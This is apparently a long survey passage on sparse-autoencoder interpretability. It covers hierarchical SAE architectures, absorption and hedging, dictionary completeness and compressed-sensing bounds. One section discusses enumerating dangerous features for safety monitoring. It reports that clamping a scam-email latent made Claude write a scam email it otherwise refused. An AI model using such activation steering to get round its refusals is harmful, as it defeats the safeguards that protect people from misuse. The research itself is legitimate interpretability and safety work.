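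One test compared a Matryoshka SAE with a flat SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The flat SAE used a batch top-k rule, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between inputs. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE reduced the absorption rate on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of latents needed per letter from three to one. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the flat SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. On a model trained on chess games, where the features of the board are known, Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage.

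Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly further but made Gemma's predictions from the rebuilt vectors much worse. Using three groups improved the predictions but increased absorption.

### Feature hedging

The small inner dictionaries also create a problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, its latent tends to mix them.

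The animal example shows why. Suppose 2% of sentences are about dogs, with the vector (1, 1), and 8% are about other animals, with the vector (1, 0). The rest have the vector (0, 0). If an SAE has a single latent with the direction (1, 0), its average squared error is 0.020. The best direction is (0.97, 0.23), which lowers the error to 0.015. But the SAE then reconstructs a sentence about a sparrow as (0.95, 0.22), as if it were partly about a dog.

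Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data in which the child was present on 20% of the parent's inputs. The latent's overlap with the child was about a quarter of its overlap with the parent, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including the child's direction does not make the latent activate more often.

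Hedging can occur without nesting. If two features occur together less often than they would by chance, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. The table compares hedging with absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure to activate few latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child | Any correlation |
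| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the parent latent | Silent on some inputs | Includes part of the child |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should lose some of what the new latents now represent. On Gemma-2-2B, this happened in dictionaries of every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was strongest at 4,096 and below. The first group in Bussmann and colleagues' main SAE has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where the effect was strongest.

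Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's reading vector, while absorption subtracts some, as in the reading vector (1, −1) that stops "animal" from activating on dog sentences. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted the terms of the Matryoshka loss differently so that the two errors would roughly cancel. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents.

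On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested dictionaries, each weighted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. This improved several scores compared with both equal weights and a flat SAE, although higher inner weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every feature. Choosing the weights remains a compromise because the method leaves both causes in place.

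### A small dictionary for each parent

A Matryoshka SAE does not record which latent is whose parent. The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* makes these links part of the network. Each parent latent has its own small dictionary of children, and the SAE processes a vector as follows:

1. An ordinary top-k encoder selects 32 parents.
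2. For each selected parent, the SAE maps the activation vector into a small space of four or eight dimensions that belongs to that parent.
3. Within that space, it selects the most active of the parent's 16 or 64 children.
4. It adds up the contributions of the selected parents and children.

On a sentence about a dog, "animal" could add (1, 0) and its child "dog" could add (0, 1). On a sentence about a kettle, the encoder does not select "animal", so none of the children of "animal" can be active. The dictionary therefore has the form that Park and colleagues recommend, with a parent direction and separate difference vectors.

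The researcher has to limit the hierarchy to two levels and choose the number of children and the size of their space. Each parent can have only one active child at a time, so if "dog" and "pet" are both children of "animal", a sentence about a pet dog can activate only one of them.

The experiments used a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. H-SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than flat top-k SAEs with as many top-level latents. With 64 children per parent, an H-SAE matched a flat SAE that used four times as much computation. The children add little computation because the H-SAE only runs the dictionaries of the selected parents. However, an H-SAE can have up to 64 active latents per input, counting 32 parents and their children, compared with 32 in the flat SAE, so some of the improvement may come from using more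 latents.

H-SAEs also showed less absorption on the first-letter task and fewer duplicate latents for different languages. For English sentences and their French translations, the sets of the eight most active latents differed by an average of 8.4 in the H-SAE and 9.8 in the flat SAE, on a scale from 0 to 16.

The learned children are not always subtypes of their parent. One "marriage" latent had children for engagement and divorce, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area had one for Stanford. These groupings are sensible, but a text about Stanford need not mention the Bay Area. The architecture requires the parent to be active whenever the child is, so the parent's activity may reflect an association in the network or only this requirement.

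### Choosing latents one at a time

MP-SAE, the method proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, leaves the dictionary flat and changes how the encoder chooses latents. It uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing:

1. Subtract the offset from the activation vector. The result is the first residual, the part that the SAE has not yet explained.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every latent's direction and select the latent with the largest value.
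3. Use that value as the latent's activation, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of steps is reached.

Suppose that "animal", "mammal" and "dog" have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that a dog sentence has the vector (3, 2, 1). With an offset of zero, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Step | Residual | Dot product with "animal" | With "mammal" | With "dog" | Selected |
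|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | "Animal" |
| 2 | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | "Mammal" |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | "Dog" |

The final residual is (0, 0, 0). After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the latent just selected, so the next latent has to explain something else. This encourages a dictionary in which parents are perpendicular to the difference vectors below them.

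The algorithm moves from broad to narrow here only because the strengths decrease in that order. With the vector (1, 2, 3), it would select "dog" first. Absorption can also still occur. If the dictionary contained a latent pointing along the whole vector (3, 2, 1), its dot product with that vector would be 3.74, so the encoder would select it first, leaving nothing for the "animal" latent to reconstruct.

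This possibility may help explain why results differ between tests. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Flat SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept the parents separate from their children but pushed the directions of siblings apart. Only MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations, though it too failed when siblings were very similar. But when Cao and colleagues trained MP-SAEs on GPT-2 small, they found more absorption and splitting than in ordinary top-k SAEs.

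MP-SAE's clearest advantage is reconstruction. On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, it explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Users can also change that number after training, and each additional latent lowers the error or leaves it unchanged. In a top-k SAE, allowing more latents than in training can increase the error. MP-SAE encodes more slowly, though, because step 2 compares the residual with the whole dictionary each time. Selecting 32 latents takes 32 rounds of comparisons, while an ordinary encoder needs one.

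MP-SAE does not require a tree in advance or produce one. Nguyen and colleagues use a similar search when the whole tree is already known. They build their dictionary by calculating one difference vector for each link in the tree from the average CLIP vectors of labelled images, without training an SAE. The search starts at the root and can only move to a child of the last concept selected, so after "animal" it can select "mammal" but not "car". It keeps several partial paths at once, so it can recover from an early mistake.

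On ImageNet pictures, this search found the correct concepts more reliably than an unrestricted search, especially with few labelled images per class. It is useful for explaining a picture in terms of known categories, but it cannot show whether the network divides animals differently, because every explanation has to follow the supplied tree.

### Learning parents across dictionaries

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting as evidence of hierarchy and try to record that hierarchy. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Every 5,000 training steps, they match each latent in the three larger dictionaries to a parent, the latent in the next smaller dictionary whose reading vector is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the least similar matches get no parent, so the result is a forest of separate trees.

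Two additions to training strengthen the links. One is a penalty on the squared distance between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. The other occasionally replaces the parent's contribution with that sum. Both fit coarse-to-fine nesting, in which a parent in one dictionary stands for a group of latents in the next, but they fit geometric refinement less well. If "animal" adds (1, 0) on a dog sentence and "dog" in the larger dictionary adds (1, 1), the penalty is 1, even though the difference between them makes the child more specific.

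Luo and colleagues tested this method on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with about 50 active latents. At the largest size, it explained 71.0% of the variance, compared with 71.2% for an SAE trained separately. Its absorption score, where higher is better, was 0.92, compared with 0.84. At the smallest size, it had no advantage (0.983 compared with 0.988). Users have to train four dictionaries together, but can then use any of them.

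To evaluate the links, Luo and colleagues built a second forest by applying the same similarity rule to separately trained SAEs. Parents and children were active together more often in the jointly trained forest, and a language model judged more of its pairs to be meaningful. The researchers also measured how often a parent's activity differed from what its children's activity predicted. This mismatch was 21.3 for the full method and 29.7 without the penalty. The judge's ratings are better evidence about the network, because the penalty directly trains parents to match their children.

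### Tree SAE and the limits of containment

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues keeps parent and child latents in one dictionary, arranged in two or four layers. Each latent has either one parent in an earlier layer or none. The encoder sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer has to rebuild the activation vector by itself, the first two layers have to rebuild it together, and so on.

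Cao and colleagues designed their approach because one latent's activations often fall within another's even when the two are unrelated. In one of their dictionaries, a latent with no recognisable meaning was active on 20% of tokens, and most of the interpretable latents were active only when it was. A latent for words about time also contained one for "Republican" and "Democrat", although it was only weakly active on those words. The containment test counts any activation above zero, so it treated these weak activations the same as strong ones.

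They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They first train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child latent is active, and scale its direction to length 1. Call this direction d*. The score for a pair is

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent),

where d_child and d_parent are the directions of the two latents. A high score means that both latents help to rebuild the child's concept. If d* is (0.71, 0.71), "animal" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), the score is 0.71. A "time" latent perpendicular to d* would score 0 as the parent of "dog". In the real example, this score separated the political latent from two children that did concern time.

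However, the score depends on how the probe is trained. With the same percentages of animal and dog sentences as before, the average dog sentence minus the average of all other sentences is (0.92, 1). Using this difference as the probe gives "animal" and "dog" a score of 0.68. But the probe that leaves the widest gap between dog sentences and all others is (0, 1), because it also has to separate dogs from sparrows. This probe is perpendicular to "animal", so "animal" would score 0 even though it is the true parent of "dog". A low score can therefore result from the choice of probe as well as from two features being unrelated.

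The Tree SAE does not calculate this score during training, but Cao and colleagues use a simplified two-latent model to argue that the layered loss and the rule for children together favour pairs that score well. Every few thousand steps, the method reassigns children that have stopped activating to parents that activate often or leave large reconstruction errors. Each reassigned child then learns whatever is useful on its new parent's inputs. This uses the latents efficiently, but the method doesn't check whether parent and child are related in meaning when it reassigns them.

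On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than top-k SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. They reconstructed the activation vectors better than both, though not as well as MP-SAEs. They also had the largest share of parent–child pairs in which both latents were among the five that best matched the child's probe. This measure somewhat favours Tree SAEs because it tests the condition they are designed to satisfy, but some of the learned pairs still failed this test. Tree SAEs also had more latents that never activated than the other designs did.

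### Results side by side

The table summarises what the researcher must choose for each method and what it gained.

| Method | Chosen in advance | Model and baseline | Reconstruction | Absorption or hierarchy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Group sizes | Gemma-2-2B, batch top-k SAE | 70% of variance, against 72% | Absorption rate 0.05, against 0.49 | About 50% more training time |
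| H-SAE | Two levels, number of children, size of their space | Gemma 2-2B, top-k SAE | Better | Less absorption | Up to twice as many active latents |
| MP-SAE | Number of steps | Four vision models, several SAEs | Better | Recovered an artificial tree, but absorbed more than top-k on GPT-2 small | Repeated comparisons with the whole dictionary |
| Feature forest | Four dictionary sizes, share without a parent | Gemma-2-2B, separately trained SAEs | 71.0% of variance, against 71.2% | Absorption score 0.92, against 0.84 (higher is better) | Four dictionaries to train |
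| Tree SAE | Layer sizes and sparsity of each layer | GPT-2 small, top-k, Matryoshka and MP-SAEs | Better than top-k and Matryoshka | Less absorption than top-k, similar to Matryoshka | More latents that never activate |

The rows use different models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only the experiments on GPT-2 small compare several methods under the same conditions. Most of the absorption results come from the first-letter task, which is weak evidence of whether a method would keep an "animal" feature active on inputs about dogs.

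### Forced single parents

The H-SAE, the feature forest and the Tree SAE all allow each child at most one parent, but Shen and colleagues found many latents with several parents.

This causes problems for features such as "pet", which an H-SAE has to repeat under "mammal" and "bird". In a Tree SAE, a "pet" latent under "mammal" cannot activate on canaries, so another latent has to represent pet birds. Someone who used only the first latent to find mentions of pets would miss pet birds. In the feature forest, "pet" can still activate on canaries because parents do not control whether their children activate, but the forest would leave out the link between "pet" and "bird".

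Bussmann and colleagues drew trees that link latents in small SAEs to narrower ones in larger SAEs. Some latents had several possible parents, but the diagrams show only the most similar one and hide the rest. Nguyen and colleagues faced the same problem in WordNet, where a concept can have several parents. Their search follows a single path, and they count it as correct if it matches any valid path.

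### Checking that a tree reflects the network

An H-SAE or a Tree SAE shows perfect containment on any data, even if the data contain no nested features, because its encoder enforces it. A user needs tests that the design does not pass automatically:

1. Train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the network with random weights, and on artificial vectors made from independent features. The links that appear there show how much structure the method creates by itself.
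2. Assign the children to random parents that are active equally often, and train again. If reconstruction and absorption are just as good, the original links carry little information.
3. Repeat the training with different random seeds, numbers of levels and numbers of children. Links that come from the network should return.
4. Test the latents on labelled sentences that played no part in training. "Animal" should be active on dogs, whales and sparrows, including animals that have their own child latent. "Pet" should be active on canaries as well as dogs.
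5. Change the activation vector and see how the network responds.

The last and most direct test is to remove a feature's contribution and measure how the network's predictions change. Cao and colleagues and Luo and colleagues judge their links by activations, directions and descriptions, which cannot show whether the network uses those links. If the network uses a shared "animal" feature, removing its contribution from sentences about dogs and sparrows should make the network less likely to predict that either animal breathes. Removing only the "dog" contribution should affect predictions about barking much more than predictions about breathing. Removing a random direction of the same size gives a baseline.

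If removing the "animal" latent changed the network's behavior on sentences about sparrows but not on sentences about dogs, the network would probably be using something else for dogs, and the link between the "animal" and "dog" latents would be misleading. An effect on both would support a shared parent feature, but it would not show that the network stores a tree, because separate "animal" and "dog" atoms that are always active together on dog sentences would produce the same result.

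## How hard it is to find every feature

A dictionary can represent "animal" and "dog" correctly and still have no latents for most of the network's other features. We need to know what a complete dictionary would contain before we can say how much is missing.

### Complete as a list or to a depth

If features are separate directions, the network has a definite list of M atoms, and a dictionary is complete if it recovers all of them. Peng and colleagues expect M to be very large for a real network, but nobody knows its value, so nobody can say what share of the atoms a dictionary contains.

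If features are nested, a dictionary can also be complete to a certain depth, which means that it has an active latent for each of an input's features down to that level of the tree. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal, and each category divides into ten equally common ones that never occur together:

| Level | Example | Features at this level | Prevalence of each | Features down to this level |
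|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Animal | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | Mammal | 10 | 1% | 11 |
| 3 | Dog | 100 | 0.1% | 111 |
| 4 | Labrador | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1,111 |

A dictionary with the top three levels has 111 of the 1,111 features, or about 10%. But it has three active latents on every animal input and leaves out only the breed. If each level adds a perpendicular vector of the same length, it also accounts for 75% of the squared length of every animal vector. A dictionary with 111 of the narrowest features, without their parents, would be the same size but would have no active latents on 89% of animal inputs.

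Coarse coverage does not require nested geometry, because a flat dictionary with an "animal" atom also covers every animal input. It is harder to say where the list of features ends. A tree could continue from breeds to individual dogs, and the list could then be complete only down to a chosen depth. If the network stops making distinctions at some level, the list ends there.

Larger dictionaries tend to add features in order of prevalence. Because real categories are not equally common, this order does not follow a tree level by level. If labradors appear in 0.05% of inputs and jellyfish in 0.01%, a dictionary may have a latent for labradors before it has one for jellyfish of any kind.

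### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on what dictionaries leave out. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. Many latents were dead by the end of training, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents | One divided by the live latents |
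|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

They then looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. To find a concept's latent, they gave the model a prompt that named the concept and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. The model described what activates each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

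Frequent concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below the value in the last column. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that Zipf's law may explain the rule. Under this law, the n-th most common concept is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one, so a dictionary that learns the N most common concepts has a cutoff proportional to 1/N. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the SAEs may have been trained on too few examples of the rare concepts, or Claude itself may represent those concepts less distinctly.

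Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them. Combinations of broader latents may still identify some of the others in the reconstructed vectors. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City.

The two larger dictionaries split some latents from the smallest one and also seemed to add new ones. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest, as we would expect if larger dictionaries describe the same things in more detail. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them. The smallest dictionary was therefore not just a coarse version of the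 others, and a dictionary is not guaranteed to cover every input, even coarsely.

### Larger dictionaries and better coverage

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Only 7% were dead, so it had more live latents than the largest dictionary for Claude, but it still left out a lot. When they replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

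Their formula for the error suggests that adding latents reduces it only so far. With 32 latents active, the formula gives an error of about 0.30 for 16 million latents and 0.20 for an unlimited number, on a scale where always guessing the average vector scores 1. The 0.20 floor describes the trend at the sizes they tested rather than a true limit. They suggest it may come from noise or from structure that latents don't capture well.

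Later releases have not always used larger dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for all sizes of its Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. But Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page for one of these models, describes dictionaries with at most about a million latents and generally recommends those with about 64,000 or 256,000. If the frequency rule for Claude also applies to Gemma 3, even the largest of these dictionaries would lack latents for most concepts that appear less than once in a million tokens.

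### Counts that level off and counts that keep growing

We could try to estimate the total number of features by enlarging the dictionary until the count stops rising. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compares this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

Instead of counting latents directly, they calculate a number of "effective features",

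F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

and pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over all inputs. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is only 1.2. In small artificial networks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

They then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents on a network with 64 neurons. The network's task was to decide whether groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The result depended on λ, the weight of the sparsity penalty:

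- With λ at 0.01, the count kept growing up to the largest dictionary.
- With λ at 0.1 or more, it levelled off.
- With λ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as the network's real structure and the continued growth as arbitrary splitting. This is plausible for a task simple enough to limit the number of meaningful features. No such limit is known for a large language model, so if the count plateaued at one setting and grew at another, we would not know which count to believe. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

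Counting effective features is also unsuited to finding dangerous features that are rarely active. In one part of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active, but the number of effective features was 5,600, because rarely active latents add little to it. A dangerous feature active on one input in a million would hardly change the total.

### Latents spent on continuous features

Some features vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with four latents, or with 24 that each respond to a short arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether this could use up latents that would otherwise represent rare features. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a circle or a sphere.)

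They treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give each feature. The total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where pᵢ is the feature's prevalence and Lᵢ is the loss on it when it has nᵢ latents. If every feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent, one latent per feature is enough, and a dictionary with N latents learns the N most common features. For a continuous feature, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little more. If the feature is common, this can be worth more than a first latent for a rare one. In a simulation with one very common continuous feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

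Suppose the loss on a continuous feature falls in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it, and the prevalence of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents in the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features.

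Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres in six to eight dimensions, where the feature always had the same strength. When its strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Those latents could already describe any point, because each axis had one for its positive direction and one for its negative.

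Their estimate of α is also doubtful. They plotted how often latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries were active against the latents' rank, found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and concluded that α might be 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should equal −(1+α), so these slopes make α negative, which rules out the problem. However, the slopes cover only part of the range, and latents may not correspond one to one to features. In a separate check on Gemma-2-2B, few latents had the near-identical neighbours we would expect if many latents covered the same shape.

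Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that trained SAEs mix two ways of capturing a shape. A small group of latents can span the whole shape, or many latents can each cover one region. The number of latents is therefore a poor guide to the number of features. Peng and colleagues argue that such shapes are still compatible with a list of atoms, because correlations between the atoms' strengths can produce them. In their dictionaries, small sets of latents recovered the shapes formed by dates and colours.

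### The argument for listing every feature

A complete list would be valuable for safety. Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers could gain confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive people if they could identify all of its features and go through them. The argument needs four premises:

1. Everything that matters to the network's behaviour is a feature with its own direction.
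2. Researchers can find all of these features.
3. They can judge each feature separately.
4. A network can't behave dangerously unless a dangerous feature is active.

Some important knowledge in a network may not have a direction. A chess program might move its knights correctly without any direction that represents the rule for knights, because many small computations together produce legal moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Some knowledge has to be tacit, since a network that looked up a stored rule would still need a way to apply it, and that can't always be another stored rule. Claude's ability to name every London borough might also be tacit, so it is weaker evidence of undiscovered features than it seems.

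Finding all the features is far beyond current methods, even if each has a direction. Templeton and colleagues thought their list was probably "orders of magnitude short" for Claude's middle layer alone, and they had no way to tell when a list would be complete. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did. They also believe that networks spread some features over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer may not show them properly.

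Features are hard to judge separately because their meaning can depend on how the network uses them. A network might have a direction that counts the steps of an internal procedure, and no set of example texts would explain it. Labels can also mislead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but according to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge. The commentary warns that naming latents after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security".

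The number of features is a problem too. At one minute each, a person would need 23 years without a break to check 12 million live latents. Language models can write the descriptions much faster, but someone then has to show that the descriptions are reliable.

Some evidence links dangerous features to dangerous behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. But a latent for a dangerous subject doesn't make a model dangerous. The researchers estimated that one latent, which was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse, contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" when Claude refused to explain how to make methamphetamine. Deleting every latent that looks harmful could therefore remove part of what makes the model refuse.

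Harmless features, such as "virus" and "easier to spread", can also combine into a harmful one. Twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, so checking every combination is impractical. An incomplete list can still help researchers notice when a known dangerous feature is active, but it can't rule out dangerous features that aren't on the list.

### Searching a tree for dangerous features

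A hierarchy could make the search much shorter. A tree with six levels below the root and ten children per parent has about 1.1 million features. Suppose we check the ten broadest features first, and at each level check only the children of those that seem suspicious. If two of every ten features we check seem suspicious, we check 630 in total.

The shortcut works only if every ancestor of a dangerous feature looks suspicious. For example, "ways to make a virus spread more easily" could be a child of "virus", which is a child of "biology", so anyone who skipped "biology" because it seemed harmless would never find it.

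The mistake would be hard to notice because the dangerous child feature is so rare. Suppose "biology" is active on 1% of tokens and the child on one in 100 million. Then only one in a million activations of "biology" involves the child, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 random examples of "biology" being active has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. By the frequency rule for Claude, a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents before the child was likely to have its own. Even then, the child's latent could absorb the parent's direction, and the "biology" latent would be inactive on the inputs that someone monitoring it most wanted to catch.

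If the parent does stay active, it can serve as a first filter. Monitoring "biology" would cut the text to examine by 99% while keeping dangerous cases that nobody had thought to name. A more precise test would still have to find the one in a million that matters.

A tree organised by subject may also be the wrong one to search. The latent for drugs, theft and violence groups texts by harm rather than by topic, so a search could start from latents like it instead of from biology. Researchers would first need to test whether this latent responds to technical text about making a virus spread, which may contain none of the usual signs of crime or abuse.

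## The measurements and training data each assumption requires

Knowing that features are nested can reduce the data needed to find them, where "data" can mean measurements of one input or the inputs themselves. Decoding an input with a known dictionary requires enough measurements of that input, while learning the dictionary requires enough inputs. Each neuron in a layer supplies one measurement, so the network's design fixes the number of measurements per input at d, the number of neurons in the layer. Researchers can collect more inputs, but this takes more resources.

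### Decoding with a known tree

The earlier compressed-sensing result requires on the order of k log(M/k) measurements for k active features out of M, and it allows any combination of features to be active. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) proved that a number proportional to k is enough, regardless of M, if the active features form a rooted tree. In such a tree, every active feature's parent is also active, up to a single root.

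Baraniuk and colleagues' main example was wavelets, which describe a signal at finer and finer scales. A sudden jump in the signal produces a chain of large coefficients from the coarsest scale to the finest, so the large coefficients tend to form a tree. A standard decoder called CoSaMP repeatedly estimates the coefficients, keeps the k largest and corrects the remaining error. Baraniuk and colleagues changed CoSaMP to keep the best k coefficients that form a rooted tree.

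On artificial signals with 1,024 coefficients, trimmed so that the nonzero coefficients formed an exact tree, the tree decoder achieved almost perfect recovery from 3k measurements, while CoSaMP needed 5k. Doubling the signal length increased the number CoSaMP needed by about k but did not change the number the tree decoder needed. The gap depends on the baseline. In a related test, a decoder that minimises the sum of absolute values needed 4.5k measurements, compared with 3.5k for the tree decoder.

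### Counting the possible active sets

A tree saves measurements because it leaves fewer active sets to tell apart. A binary tree with seven nodes has 35 sets of three nodes, but only five of them form a rooted tree. According to a theorem that Baraniuk and colleagues use, a random measurement matrix is very likely to work if

d ≥ (2 / cδ²) × (ln(2S) + k ln(12/δ) + t).

S is the number of allowed active sets, δ is the distortion that the decoder can tolerate, c is a constant, and the chance of failure is at most e^(−t). The term with S roughly accounts for the measurements needed to identify which features are active. The next term roughly accounts for those needed to estimate their strengths, and a tree structure does not reduce it.

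If each node has b children, the number of rooted trees with k nodes is at most (bk)! / (k! × ((b − 1)k + 1)!). The table applies this bound to a dictionary of 131,072 features, of which 64 are active. The third column gives log₂ S, the number of bits needed to specify the active set. The last column uses the theorem with δ = 0.1 and leaves out t.

| Allowed active sets | Example | Bits to specify the set | Measurements, relative to no structure |
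|---|---|---|---|
| Any 64 features | Flat dictionary | 792 | 100% |
| Rooted tree, 2 children per node | Wavelets | At most 118 | 45% |
| Rooted tree, 100 children per node | Broad categories with many members | At most 500 | 76% |
| 32 parents, each with one of its three children | Many small families | 413 | 69% |

Wide branching removes much of the gain. Encoding an active feature takes about 12 bits without structure, 2 bits in the binary tree and 8 bits in the wide tree, which has 100 children per node. The figures for the two rooted trees are upper limits because the formula allows trees of any depth. A wide tree of this size has only three levels below the root, which lowers its total to roughly 400 bits, still more than three times the binary tree's total.

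*Information Theoretic Limits for Standard and One-Bit Compressed Sensing with Graph-Structured Sparsity* (Barik and Honorio, 2018) proves that no decoder can do much better. Up to a factor of log k, a binary tree requires on the order of k measurements and an unrestricted set requires k log(M/k). The paper's more general formula for features connected in a graph also includes k times the logarithm of the number of neighbours a feature can have, so the extra measurements needed for wide branching are not specific to one decoder.

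A language model's features probably form many separate trees rather than one, since "is a question" has no obvious place under "animal". Chen, Li and Huang (2012), in *Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing*, give the measurement requirement for T independent trees, each with k of its M features active, as Tk + T log(M/k). Each tree therefore adds its own logarithmic term. In the last row of the table, the 64 active features belong to 32 trees, so a decoder must choose 32 times among thousands of families.

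A tree structure doesn't reduce the number of measurements an ordinary SAE needs, because its encoder scores each latent separately. The reduction requires a decoder that searches for sets of active latents that fit the tree.

### Examples needed to learn a dictionary

When the dictionary is unknown, comparing the number of unknowns with the number of measurements gives a first estimate of how many inputs are needed. The dictionary has d × M unknown entries. Each input supplies d numbers but adds k unknown strengths, so if k is much smaller than d, about one input per feature supplies as many numbers as there are unknowns. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013) uses a similar count to suggest that a number of inputs proportional to the number of features could be enough.

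Several theorems come close to this estimate:

- For perpendicular atoms, *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) proves that a number of examples proportional to M is enough. A smaller order of growth is impossible even if someone supplies all the strengths.
- For any dictionary with as many atoms as neurons, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that on the order of M log M examples determine the answer.
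- For dictionaries with more atoms than neurons, *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) also needs only slightly more than M, under stricter conditions.

With 131,072 atoms, M log M is about 1.5 million, whereas SAE training commonly uses hundreds of millions or billions of activation vectors. Noise is one reason for the difference. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) shows that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy when there is no noise, but much faster, as a power of the accuracy, when there is noise.

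A more important reason is that these theorems assume that all atoms are about equally common. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, describe theirs as the first to allow very different frequencies. If the rarest atom is active on a share p of the inputs and the allowed error is ε, each round of their algorithm needs on the order of

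log M / (p³ε²)

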